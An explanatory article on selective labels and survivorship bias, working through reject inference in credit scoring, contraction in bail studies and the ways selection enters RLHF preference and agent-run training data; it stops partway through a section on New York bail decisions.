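# Selective labels and survivorship in reward data for AI training

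## What selective labels are and how reward data is made

Selective labels are data in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes are observed. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases the defendant, and a hospital may learn whether a patient has an infection only if a clinician orders the test. A model trained on the recorded outcomes must then make predictions for everyone, including people whose outcomes were never recorded. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named the problem in a study of bail. Econometricians had been writing about it since the 1970s, and in credit scoring, methods that estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid are called reject inference.

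The data used to teach AI systems what to aim for has the same structure. Developers collect judgements of a model's outputs, such as which of two answers is better, whether a user clicked thumbs-up, or whether an attempt at a task passed its check. They then train the model to produce more of what scored well. This reward data covers only some answers, people and attempts. The effect on the model depends on why the rest are missing, and the older fields have developed most of the vocabulary for describing this.

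### The set-up

Each case has recorded features X, an outcome Y and a selection indicator S, which is 1 if Y is observed and 0 if it is not. In lending, X is the application form and credit file, Y is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment, and S is 1 for an accepted applicant. The lender has X for every applicant but Y only for those it accepted. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) write the observed outcome as the product of S and Y, so every rejected applicant has a zero that carries no information about Y.

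The target population is all the cases the model will have to judge, labelled or not. For that population the wanted quantity is E[Y | X], the average outcome among cases with features X. Training on the labelled cases estimates E[Y | X, S = 1]. As De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out, that answers a different question. In lending terms, it is the chance of default for an applicant whom a loan officer has already judged good enough to accept. A line of algebra gives the size of the gap:

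E[Y | X, S = 1] − E[Y | X] = Cov(Y, S | X) / P(S = 1 | X)

The numerator is the covariance between outcome and selection among cases with identical features. If it is zero, the labelled cases are representative of the rest. If officers tend to turn away people who would have defaulted, the covariance is negative and the labelled data understate the default rate. The denominator is the propensity, the probability that a case with features X receives a label. A given covariance therefore produces a larger bias where few cases have labels.

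Statisticians sort missing labels by what S depends on. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, set out the definitions for credit:

- Labels are missing completely at random if S depends on neither X nor Y, as when a bank accepts applicants by lottery.
- They are missing at random if P(S = 1 | X, Y) = P(S = 1 | X). A bank that always follows a scorecard computed from X fits this case.
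- They are missing not at random if S still depends on Y among cases with the same X. An officer who overrules the scorecard because of a court judgment that X does not include produces this case.

The middle term, "missing at random", misleads many people. Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014), in *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?*, stress that it allows large systematic differences between the seen and unseen values, so long as other recorded variables explain them entirely. Whether the condition holds also depends on which variables are included, as Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make explicit in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*. For example, the officer's overrides may become missing at random once the court judgment is recorded. But Mathur and colleagues prove that adding even a fully recorded variable can break the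 condition.

The usual correction for labels missing at random is inverse propensity weighting, which counts each labelled case 1/P(S = 1 | X) times. A kind of case that gets a label one time in ten counts tenfold. The method requires overlap, meaning that every kind of case in the target population has some chance of a label. When overlap is weak, the estimate depends heavily on a few records, since a labelled case with a propensity of 1 percent counts a hundred times. Where there is no overlap, there are no labelled cases to weight. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that expert decisions violate this condition almost by design, because the cases every expert finds obvious never enter the labelled data. Some defendants are ineligible for bail under any judge, so a model's predictions about them are pure extrapolation.

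### An example with 1,000 applicants

Suppose 1,000 loan applicants look identical on paper, so X is the same for all of them. Half would have a 10 percent chance of defaulting on a loan, and the other half would have a 50 percent chance. The loan officer cannot tell the two halves apart from the form, but has a hunch from the interview and accepts 80 percent of the safer half and 20 percent of the riskier half.

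| | Applicants | Accepted | Defaults among accepted | Rejected | Defaults had the lender accepted them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer half | 500 | 400 | 40 | 100 | 10 |
| Riskier half | 500 | 100 | 50 | 400 | 200 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 90 (18%) | 500 | 210 (42%) |

The true default rate is 300 in 1,000, or 30 percent, but the lender's records show 18 percent. The formula above gives the same 12-point gap, since the covariance is −0.06 and the propensity is 0.5.

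Reweighting on X leaves the estimated default rate at 18 percent. Every applicant has the same X and therefore the same propensity of one half, so every accepted borrower counts double, giving 180 defaults in a weighted 1,000. A million applicants would also yield 18 percent, with a narrower confidence interval. Although the officer never saw an outcome, acceptance depends on the outcome, since the lender accepted 59 percent of those who would repay and 30 percent of those who would default. The outcomes are therefore missing not at random, and the lender cannot detect this from its own table.

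If the officer had written the hunch down, the repair would work. Safer borrowers would count 1/0.8 = 1.25 times and riskier ones 1/0.2 = 5 times, which gives 50 + 250 = 300 defaults in 1,000. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) calls such unrecorded inputs "intangibles" and identifies them as the obstacle to filling in the unseen outcomes without bias. D'Amour encountered the problem while consulting for a microlending company.

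Without the hunch or any further assumptions, the data still give a range for the overall default rate. The 500 rejected applicants might all have repaid or all have defaulted, so the rate lies between 9 and 59 percent. The width of this range, 50 points, equals the share of applicants without a label. Liu and colleagues reason the same way when they place no restriction on selection, since any default rate from 0 to 1 among the unlabelled applicants fits the observed data. They get a single answer only by assuming that labels are missing at random and that the probability of being labelled stays above some positive minimum.

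### When selection does no harm

Selection can do almost no harm when the lender decides on X alone and the model is correctly specified, meaning that it can represent the true relation between X and Y. Because the lender uses only X, that relation is the same among accepted and rejected applicants, so ordinary fitting on the accepted ones recovers it, given enough overlap between the two groups. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) traces the result for simple models to work by Shimodaira in 2000. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) gives a stronger result. For a large class of such problems, plain maximum likelihood on the selected data reaches the best error rate any method can achieve, and it needs fewer examples than reweighting.

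Correct specification is a strong assumption. Take three risk scores, 0, 1 and 2, with true average losses of 0, 1 and 4, and a model that can only fit a straight line. If nearly all labelled cases have scores 0 and 1, the fitted line is close to "loss equals score" and predicts a loss of 2 at score 2, half the true average. If the three scores are equally common in the target population, the best line for that population predicts about 3.7 there. Reweighting the labelled cases recovers this second line, provided some cases at score 2 have labels. A model that fits a separate value for each score doesn't need reweighting.

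Gogolashvili and colleagues prove the general version for kernel ridge regression, a flexible curve-fitting method. The fit converges to the model's best approximation for the mix of cases the weights imply, and the mix stops mattering once the model can represent the true relationship. They see this as one reason very large models are less affected by selection on X. A larger model doesn't help with the officer's hunch, however, because even the most flexible model would still fit 18 percent.

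Kozodoi and colleagues note that testing a scorecard only on accepted borrowers overstates its performance, even when labels are missing at random, because the test set leaves out the applicants the lender thought riskiest.

### Label error and survivorship

Careless record-keeping can turn a missing label into a wrong one. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, study hospital data in which untested patients are recorded as healthy. An analyst who keeps the indicator of who was tested can treat an untested patient's zero as "unknown". If the analyst drops the indicator, that zero counts as "no disease", and any group that clinicians undertest looks healthier than it is. In the example above, a lender who recorded all rejected applicants as "no default" would compute a default rate of 9 percent.

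Label error can occur without selection. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes judgements that are all present but lean one way because of the state the raters were in. In an illustration, the chance of preferring one answer moves from 0.50 to 0.53. A model trained on such judgements learns the same bias, and more data of the same kind does not reliably remove it. Researchers can find label error by rating labelled cases again, but to find selection they need labels for cases that have none. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) covers both problems in one framework, along with the possibility that the decision itself changes the outcome.

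Survivorship is selection on the outcome, where cases remain in the data because they succeeded. If the lender's archive kept only the files of repaid loans, it would hold 410 files and no defaults. Every failure would have zero probability of staying in the data, whatever its features. Mathur and colleagues assume the opposite in their results, that every combination of values, outcomes included, has a positive chance of complete observation. When a kind of case has no chance of appearing, no finite weight can restore it. In one respect survivorship is an easier problem than selective labels, because somebody saw the failures before discarding them and could have kept a few, whereas nobody ever sees whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

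### How reward data is made

A language model is first trained to predict text. To make it a useful assistant, developers then train it on judgements of its output. The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides into three steps: teaching the model to follow instructions, fitting a second model to human preferences, and optimising the first model against the second model's scores.

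Preference data starts from prompts, the questions or requests put to the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives typical figures. Developers gather 50,000 to 100,000 prompts from real traffic and synthetic sources, and sample four to eight answers to each from several models. Raters, the people paid to judge outputs, then see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Each human comparison costs two to five dollars. A language model acting as judge costs about a tenth of that and agrees with humans 85 to 90 percent of the time. The finished dataset has 100,000 to 500,000 pairs of answers.

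Next comes the reward model, which takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns one number, r(x, y). It is usually a language model with its output layer replaced by a single score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores mean a coin toss, a lead of 1 means that the first answer wins 73 percent of the time, and a lead of 2 means 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r, the loss to minimise is

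−log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

The loss is about 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2 and about 2.13 when it trails by 2, so confident mistakes dominate.

The probabilities depend only on differences between scores. Adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to one prompt changes nothing, so the comparisons contain no information on whether an answer is good in absolute terms. The formula also assumes that one score per answer fits all raters. That assumption is false where people disagree systematically, however large the network that produces the scores. The assurance that selection doesn't harm a correctly specified model therefore doesn't automatically apply here. Ordinary validation doesn't settle the matter either. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* treats 68 to 75 percent accuracy on held-out comparisons as good, but if those comparisons went through the same selection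 as the training pairs, that accuracy doesn't show how well the model does on the cases left out.

The third step trains the policy, which is the language model itself seen as a rule π that gives each possible answer a probability. Lambert writes the objective as a reward minus a penalty:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y is an answer that the policy generates, π_ref is the model before this step, and KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far apart two probability distributions are. A larger β keeps the policy closer to π_ref. In lending, a credit model scores whichever applicants turn up, but training a policy changes its answers to raise their scores. The target population therefore shifts during training, and it can move towards kinds of answer that no rater ever compared. The KL penalty limits this shift, but it measures distance from the starting model, which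 may differ from distance from the labelled answers.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is a simpler alternative. The developer generates many answers per prompt (10 to 30 or more, according to Lambert), scores them, and trains the model to imitate the best ones. The rule for choosing the best answers affects which prompts stay in the training data. In Lambert's worked example of five prompts with four answers each, keeping the top answer per prompt preserves all five prompts, but keeping the top five answers overall takes two from the third prompt and none from the fifth, so the fifth is dropped.

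Current training recipes combine these parts. Where a program can check the result, as in mathematics or coding, developers often use the check itself as the reward. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, developers working on reasoning and agents often skip preference tuning. An agent here is a model that acts over many steps, calling tools and reading the results. A run is one complete attempt at a task.

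### Where selection enters

Selection enters the pipeline at four points: answers, raters, users and runs.

Selection begins with the choice of which answers to compare, because a preference is recorded only for pairs shown to a rater. Eight answers to one prompt form 28 pairs, so 100,000 prompts yield 2.8 million pairs, and labeling them all at two to five dollars each would cost between 5.6 and 14 million dollars. Developers therefore label only some pairs, and answers that nobody sampled cannot be compared at all. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) observe in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that overlap between literal texts is unattainable, since raters see a tiny fraction of possible texts and usually judge each only once. A reward model instead needs overlap in the features that drive preference. If every answer on a professional topic is formal, for example, no number of comparisons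 can separate the value of formality from the effect of the topic.

The developer next decides which raters to hire and which of their judgements to keep. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a pipeline in which three raters judge each pair and the developer discards pairs with less than 70 percent agreement. Two out of three is only 67 percent, so the developer keeps a pair only if all three raters agree.

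Users of a released chatbot also provide feedback, by reacting to its answers or by saying nothing. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) identifies two difficulties. Silence does not mean dislike, so an answer that gets no reaction is unlabelled, like the untested patient. Some answers are also more likely than others to draw a reaction, so the propensity varies from answer to answer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar add a third difficulty, that users often write the prompts whose answers they score. Medical experts ask specialised questions and also like technical answers, so a model trained on their clicks may learn that jargon earns approval when the approval depended on who was asking.

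Selecting runs by their outcome produces survivorship, because failed runs drop out of the training data. *WebWatcher* (2025), which presents an agent that researches questions using text and images, kept a run for training only if its final answer matched the known correct one. It then removed runs with inconsistent steps and runs with fewer than three tool calls. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through a computer's command line, warns that such filters can discard the failed installations and abandoned repairs from which a model would learn to diagnose and recover. Reinforcement learning on all runs avoids that loss, because failures stay in the data with a low score. But an attempt that the model never makes has a propensity of zero even before filtering, and *What Broke & Why* notes that training cannot reinforce it.

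## Lending: learning from accepted borrowers only

A scorecard is a model that predicts an applicant's chance of default from their application. When a lender follows a scorecard, its lending decisions also determine the training data for the next one. The lender grants loans to applicants below a risk threshold, waits to see who repays, and retrains on all the loans granted so far. Rejected applicants have no repayment outcome, so each round adds data only about applicants below the threshold.

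Kozodoi and colleagues simulated 500 rounds of this cycle. For one feature, the accepted cases included no values between −3 and 1, although the applicant population peaked inside that range. The scorecard still improved over the rounds because it had more data, but it never performed as well as one trained on all applicants' outcomes. The default rate among the applicants it would accept was about six percentage points higher on average. In *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025) studied the same dynamic on commonly used loan datasets and found a slight decline in accuracy.

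Selection can also remove a variable altogether. *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection* (Banasik and Crook, 2007) points out that a lender that turns down every unemployed applicant cannot estimate the effect of unemployment from its own loans. The defaults in its records are also unusual because they come mostly from people who looked like good borrowers, since the lender turned away those who didn't.

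### Ways to fill in the missing outcomes

The lender still has the application forms of the people it rejected, and reject inference is the practice of using them in training. The crudest method labels every reject as a default and retrains on all applicants. This assumes that the lender never turned away a good borrower. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, 290 of the 500 rejects would have repaid, so this method raises the estimated default rate to 59 percent when the true rate is 30 percent.

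In hard cutoff augmentation, the lender trains a model on accepted borrowers, uses it to score rejected applicants, labels those above a chosen risk cutoff as bad and the rest as good, and then retrains on everyone. This assumes that what the model learned from accepted borrowers also holds for rejected applicants. Converting each predicted probability into a good or bad label adds further error. Suppose 100 rejected applicants each have a 30 percent predicted chance of default and the cutoff is 50 percent. All 100 enter the data as good borrowers, although the model's predictions imply 30 expected defaults.

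*Reject Inference Methods in Credit Scoring* (Ehrhardt, Biernacki and colleagues, 2021) analyses this method for logistic regression, the usual scorecard model, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability. The paper shows that the bias remains however large the sample is, even when labels are missing at random, and that it pushes predictions towards 0 and 1. A softer version, fuzzy augmentation, gives each reject a fractional label equal to its predicted probability. The paper proves that retraining with these labels returns exactly the coefficients of the accepted-only model, because the labels come from that model and it already fits them perfectly.

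Parcelling relies on a judgement from outside the data. The analyst sorts applicants into score bands, multiplies the default rate predicted from accepted borrowers in each band by a "prudence factor" greater than 1, and assigns default labels to rejects at the raised rate. The method can work when outcomes are missing not at random, but only if the analyst knows how much riskier the rejects are. Ehrhardt and colleagues stress that nobody can estimate or test the factor from the lender's data, and mention 1.15 as common in-house practice. In the example of 1,000 applicants, the right factor would have been 2.33, because 42 percent of rejects would have defaulted, compared with 18 percent of accepted borrowers. A factor of 1.15 would have raised the estimated overall default rate from 18 percent to 19.

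The adjustment can even go in the wrong direction. Some applicants have no repayment record because they took a better offer elsewhere, and they may well be safer than the borrowers who took the loan.

Reweighting, which credit scorers also call augmentation, leaves rejected applicants unlabelled and weights accepted borrowers to represent them. The analyst fits a model of who gets accepted, sorts all applicants into bands by that model's score, and gives each accepted borrower in a band the weight (A + R) / A, where A and R are the numbers of accepted and rejected applicants in the band. This is inverse propensity weighting in bands, so it requires overlap and labels that are missing at random.

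### Heckman's two equations

James Heckman, an economist, proposed a method in the 1970s that models the lender's decision alongside the borrower's behaviour. Banasik and Crook set it up for credit as two equations:

default: d* = f₁(X₁) + ε₁

acceptance: a* = f₂(X₂) + ε₂

The lender accepts an applicant when a* is at least zero, and an accepted borrower defaults when d* is at least zero. The term ε₂ contains unrecorded influences on the decision, such as a loan officer's hunch from an interview. If the hunch helped predict default, ε₁ and ε₂ are correlated, and the method estimates that correlation together with both equations.

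The correction works because a surprising acceptance is informative. If an applicant with a very poor file got a loan, the officer probably had a strong unrecorded reason, so the applicant is likely to be safer than the file suggests. In Heckman's original version, with a continuous outcome and normally distributed errors, the average of ε₁ among accepted cases is ρσ₁ · φ(f₂)/Φ(f₂), where ρ is the correlation between the errors, σ₁ is the standard deviation of ε₁, ε₂ has a standard deviation of 1, and φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution. The ratio is large when acceptance looked unlikely. Adding this term to the outcome equation removes the bias. In 1985, Meng and Schmidt adapted the model to yes-or-no outcomes such as default, using a bivariate probit.

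Heckman's method therefore accounts for the officer's hunch directly, which reweighting cannot do. But it relies on the assumed shape of the error distribution, and in practice it also needs a variable that affects acceptance without directly affecting default. Banasik and Crook go through the possible cases and find that the method helps only when unrecorded factors influenced both acceptance and repayment. If the lender applied a scorecard mechanically, ε₂ is zero and there is no correlation to estimate. This is true even if the old scorecard used a variable that the new one lacks, which can by itself make outcomes missing not at random.

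A related approach looks for a "shadow variable", one that predicts repayment but has no influence on acceptance once the outcome and the other features are known. *Reject inference in consumer credit scoring with nonignorable missing data* used a model for data missing not at random and reported estimates that differed significantly from those of a model that ignored refused customers. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, reproduced the published results exactly but concluded that the data contained no usable shadow variable. A second, much larger credit dataset had none either. The problem is general because a lender trying to predict default will use any recorded characteristic that predicts it, and that characteristic then influences acceptance.

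### A lender that accepted almost everyone

Data on accepted loans alone cannot show which of these methods works. Jonathan Crook and John Banasik, at the University of Edinburgh, used data from a lender that occasionally accepted nearly all applicants to find out how the people it usually rejected would behave. The lender also recorded what it would normally have decided. Of the 12,208 applicants, 35 percent were "bad", meaning their accounts went to debt recovery within 12 months.

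Crook and Banasik, in *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?*, measured performance mainly by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer, where 0.5 is chance. A model trained only on people the lender would normally have accepted scored 0.782 on all applicants, and a model trained on everyone scored 0.784, so reject inference had almost no room to improve the model. The lender's normal rule would have accepted about two-thirds of applicants, and nearly 30 percent of those defaulted, so the accepted group already contained many examples of default.

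To create a harder test, the two researchers fitted a selection rule on the 2,540 Scottish applicants and used it to rank the 9,668 from England and Wales. The strictest version treated only the top fifth as accepted, of whom 89 percent repaid, compared with 45 percent of the bottom fifth. The table gives results from their 2007 paper for models trained only on the accepted applicants in this version and tested on both accepted and rejected applicants.

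| Training method | AUC on all applicants |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, rejects ignored | .782 |
| Logistic regression, reweighted | .736 |
| Probit, rejects ignored | .784 |
| Heckman-type bivariate probit | .784 |
| Bivariate probit with reweighting | .750 |
| Logistic regression trained on all applicants | .805 |

Reweighting made the model clearly worse because it relied on a few accepted borrowers who poorly represented the rejects. Of the 1,289 accepted training cases, 167 resembled rejects, according to the acceptance model, and they had to stand in for 5,157 actual rejects. At the bottom of the ranking, 37 accepted borrowers represented 4,641 applicants, about 125 each. By the paper's counts, 90 percent of the 167 repaid, compared with 61 percent of the rejects. The Heckman-type model did no harm, but it had nothing to correct because the estimated correlation between the two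 errors was −.03, indistinguishable from zero.

The accepted-only model classified 70.2 percent of all applicants correctly, compared with 73.7 percent for the model trained on everyone. Crook and Banasik closed about two-thirds of that gap by moving the cut-off to match the true overall default rate, without changing the coefficients. Knowing that rate helped more than any adjustment to the model. They had hoped to estimate it by extrapolation, their name for the hard-cutoff method, but the estimate was too inaccurate, and they called the method "both useless and harmless".

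Ehrhardt and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from theory, then tested it on three loan portfolios from Crédit Agricole Consumer Finance, a large European lender. They gradually raised the acceptance cut-off, hid the outcomes of customers below it, and compared the methods on customers whose outcomes they knew. No method was consistently better than logistic regression on the accepted customers, and the best method varied with the portfolio and the share of customers rejected. This may explain why earlier studies contradicted one another, since many used a single portfolio and a single rejection rate. But the hidden customers had all passed the lender's real checks, so the experiment doesn't cover the people the lender actually turned away.

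### A test set of randomly approved loans

Kozodoi and colleagues had repayment outcomes for applicants who would normally have been rejected, because Monedo, an online lender making small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random. They kept these for testing and trained on 39,579 ordinary accepted loans and 18,047 rejected applications, each with 2,409 features. Among the ordinary accepted loans, 39 percent went bad, compared with 66 percent of the randomly approved ones. Since Monedo had historically accepted 20 to 40 percent of applicants, these rates imply that 73 to 84 percent of its rejects would have gone bad and the other 16 to 27 percent would have repaid.

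Their own method, bias-aware self-learning, builds on self-learning, in which a model labels the unlabelled cases it is most confident about, adds them to its training data and repeats. With selective labels this can go badly wrong, because the model may be confidently mistaken about people unlike any it has seen. The modified procedure has four steps:

1. Remove the rejects that least resemble accepted borrowers, since any label for them would be a guess. Also remove those that most resemble them, since they add little.
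2. Draw a random sample of the remaining rejects and score it with a simple logistic regression trained on the labelled cases. Label only those with very high or very low scores, and add more bad cases than good ones, because default is more common among rejects.
3. Train the actual scorecard, a more powerful model built from many decision trees, on the accepted loans plus the newly labelled rejects.
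4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the scorecard stops improving on a validation set that includes rejects.

The method assumes that logistic regression can extrapolate a short distance beyond the accepted borrowers, and it labels only some of the rejected applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues found that labelling a small, carefully chosen set of rejects improved the scorecard, with most of the gain coming from the filter in the first step. Trying to remove all the bias made the scorecard worse because it added too many wrong labels.

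The next table compares ten training methods on the randomly approved loans. The bad rate is an average over policies that accept the safest 20 to 40 percent of applicants. The last column gives each method's average rank across four performance measures.

| Training method | AUC | Bad rate among accepted | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-aware self-learning | .817 | 22.1% | 1.72 |
| Parcelling | .804 | 24.0% | 3.83 |
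| Reweighting | .804 | 23.5% | 3.91 |
| Two-step Heckman model | .803 | 23.8% | 4.03 |
| Ignore rejects | .798 | 23.9% | 4.12 |
| Hard cutoff augmentation | .803 | 24.6% | 4.84 |
| Labels from credit bureau scores | .798 | 25.1% | 5.69 |
| Bivariate probit | .744 | 30.2% | 8.53 |
| Bias-removing autoencoder | .730 | 30.6% | 8.77 |
| Label all rejects as bad | .668 | 31.4% | 9.56 |

Only four methods ranked above ignoring the rejected applicants, three of them only barely. The fourth, self-learning, was clearly ahead, raising AUC from .798 to .817. The autoencoder, a neural network that re-encodes the features so that accepted borrowers look more like the whole population, performed poorly with so many features.

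This doesn't necessarily conflict with the negative results from Edinburgh and Crédit Agricole, which concern logistic regression. Ehrhardt and colleagues note that selection can bias decision trees even when labels are missing at random. Trees also cannot extrapolate beyond the feature values in their training data, so well-chosen rejects could help a tree-based scorecard more than a logistic one. Still, the result comes from a single lender, where several of the researchers worked. Monedo's approvals were fully automated, which suggests that its missing labels depended mostly on recorded features.

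In the simulation, self-learning recovered about a quarter of the loss that selection caused. It helped mainly when the lender accepted fewer than 20 percent of applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues also introduced manual overrides based on a feature hidden from the scorecard, which made labels missing not at random. Heckman's model performed very badly with few or no overrides, but it did better than self-learning once overrides affected more than about 20 percent of applications. A lender therefore needs to know how it made past decisions before choosing between the two methods, and its loan records don't contain that information.

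### Evaluation suffers more than training

In the same simulation, a lender that tested its scorecard on accepted borrowers would have expected about 1 percent bad loans, but the rate on a representative set of applicants was 21 percent. Selection made the scorecard about six points worse and led the lender to underestimate its bad-loan rate by about twenty points. The Edinburgh data show the same pattern. Under the strictest acceptance rule, training on accepted cases alone lowered AUC by .023, while testing on accepted cases overstated it by .083. Crook and Banasik called this overstatement the "accept analysis delusion", and it grew as the acceptance rule became stricter.

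Kozodoi and colleagues propose a remedy called Bayesian evaluation, which adds rejected applicants to the test set. Each reject gets a random label, drawn with the default probability that an earlier scorecard gave that applicant. The analyst computes the performance measure on accepts and rejects together, then repeats this with new random labels until the average settles. On the Monedo data, this cut the typical error in estimating AUC from .123 to .011. Reweighting the accepted test cases gave an error of .128, slightly worse than using the accepts alone without reweighting.

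Doubly robust evaluation also did badly. It combines propensity weights with a model that predicts the missing outcomes, and in theory it is unbiased if either component is correct. Its typical error in estimating the bad rate was .117, compared with .036 for accepted-only testing and .013 for Bayesian evaluation. Kozodoi and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of predicting outcomes from thousands of features. They also had to adapt the method, because it normally requires an observed outcome for every decision made, and a rejection produces none.

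Bayesian evaluation takes its labels for rejects from an old scorecard, which may itself have learned from selected data. In the example of 1,000 identical-looking applicants, such a scorecard would give every reject an 18 percent chance of default, and the evaluation would repeat the error. The method still helps because most rejects' application forms already suggest higher risk than those of accepted borrowers, and accepted-only testing leaves those forms out. In the simulations, its estimates became less accurate when labels were missing not at random, but they stayed closer to the truth than accepted-only estimates. The method also requires a validation set with accepts and rejects in the same proportions as the applicant population.

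Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that better evaluation is worth more money than better training. Using better evaluation to choose an acceptance rate raised a lender's return per dollar lent by up to 5.7 percentage points, compared with up to 2.1 points from self-learning. They also report average gains per $375 loan of $29.27 from better evaluation and $2.97 from self-learning. The $29.27 figure is hard to reconcile with the percentages, since it is nearly 8 percent of $375 and so exceeds the 5.7-point maximum. The finding that evaluation brings the larger gain is therefore more trustworthy than the tenfold difference in dollars.

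Testing only on accepted borrowers can also lead an analyst to choose the worse model. In one version of the Edinburgh experiment, which coded the features as yes-or-no variables, reweighting appeared to raise AUC from .848 to .864 on accepted borrowers but lowered it from .737 to .709 on all applicants.

Recent studies report similar conflicts between measures. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) let a simulated lender approve some of the applicants it would have rejected. Accuracy was highest when the lender approved none of them, but approving some improved the quality of its rejections. Approving 2 to 5 percent was enough to reveal how severe the feedback loop was. *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion* (2025) proposes a separate performance measure for reject inference, and its companion paper, *Balancing Performance and Inclusion*, finds a trade-off between that measure and predictive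 accuracy. Ehrhardt and colleagues warn against scoring a method on rejects whose outcomes the analyst has inferred, because the test then depends on the same guesses as the model.

### Whether reject inference amplifies unfairness

Most of these methods assume that rejects are riskier than accepted borrowers. If past lenders discriminated, that assumption can carry the discrimination into the training labels, a risk raised in *Ensuring fairness in credit scoring* (2025). Suppose two groups both default at a rate of 20 percent, but the lender accepted 80 percent of the first and 50 percent of the second for reasons unrelated to repayment. Labelling all rejects as bad gives estimated default rates of 36 percent for the first group and 60 percent for the second. Parcelling with a factor of 1.5 gives 22 and 25 percent. Using the accepted loans alone gives 20 percent for both.

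Ignoring the rejects can also be unfair. If the lender held the second group to a higher standard, its accepted members would be unusually safe, and if the lender accepted very few of them, the model would have little data on the group. *Reject Inference* compares extrapolation, hard cutoff augmentation, fuzzy augmentation and parcelling on data from Lending Club, an American loan platform. Its design also includes versions of these methods modified for fairness, and a follow-up on a lender's data with a recorded sensitive attribute. The Lending Club comparison measures inferred fairness, so it has the same problem as the accuracy tests. Without the rejects' real outcomes, an analyst cannot tell whether a group's higher predicted risk reflects its behaviour or the lender's past decisions.

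## Bail and medical tests: when the decision-maker knows more than the records

An automated lender makes decisions using the same fields it later trains on, so its missing labels can be close to missing at random. Bail judges, however, have information that never reaches the data. A judge reads the file, but also watches the defendant, listens to the lawyers and may notice whether any relatives have come to court. Two defendants with identical records can therefore get different decisions for a reason that also predicts whether they would return for trial. Doctors deciding whom to test also see things that the records leave out. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) gives the examples of how much pain a patient is in and how sick the patient looks.

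As with the loan officer's hunch, the outcomes are then missing not at random, and reweighting on recorded features can't correct the bias. But courts have an advantage over a lender with a single scorecard, because many judges handle similar cases and some release far more defendants than others. A defendant whom one judge jails might have gone free under another.

### Contraction

Lakkaraju and colleagues used this variation in *The Selective Labels Problem* to compare a model with human judges, through a method they called contraction. Imagine two judges who each receive 100 defendants at random. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail to appear in court. The strict judge releases 70, of whom 12 fail to appear. The analyst then takes three steps:

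1. Rank the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by the model's predicted risk.
2. Remove the 20 with the highest predicted risk, as if the model had jailed them. This leaves 70, the number that the strict judge released.
3. Count the failures among those 70 and compare them with the strict judge's 12.

If 9 of the 20 removed defendants had failed to appear, the result is as follows.

| Who decides | Released per 100 | Failures per 100 |
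|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judge | 70 | 12 |
| Lenient judge, then the model | 70 | 9 |

Removing 20 people at random would have left about 14 failures, so the strict judge does better than chance, and the model does better still. The release rates have to match because anyone who releases fewer people will tend to have fewer failures. The comparison requires no guesses about missing outcomes, since all 90 people went free, including some whom the strict judge would have jailed.

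Cases must be randomly assigned, because if the strict judge handled more serious ones, 12 failures might be a good result. The judges must also differ in leniency, or there is nobody to remove. The method also needs many cases. With 100 defendants per judge, the standard error of the difference is about 4 points, larger than the 3-point gap in the table. With 10,000 per judge, it falls to about 0.4 points.

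Contraction gives no information about the ten people whom even the lenient judge jailed, so it can't evaluate a model that would release more than 90 percent of defendants. At lower release rates, it tests the judge and the model together, because the judge jails ten people and the model then chooses twenty more to jail. Acting alone, the model might have released some of those ten. If the lenient judge is unusually good at spotting risky defendants in person, the result also reflects the judge's skill. The result is closest to the model's own performance when the model would have jailed the same ten people.

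### Bail decisions in New York City

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Their main outcome was failure to appear, because state law required judges to consider only flight risk. They used each defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not race, to train an algorithm that combined many decision trees.

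Judges released 48.5 percent of the defendants whom the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1 percent, and more than half of those released failed to appear. This failure rate doesn't depend on any missing outcomes, because it covers only defendants who were released.

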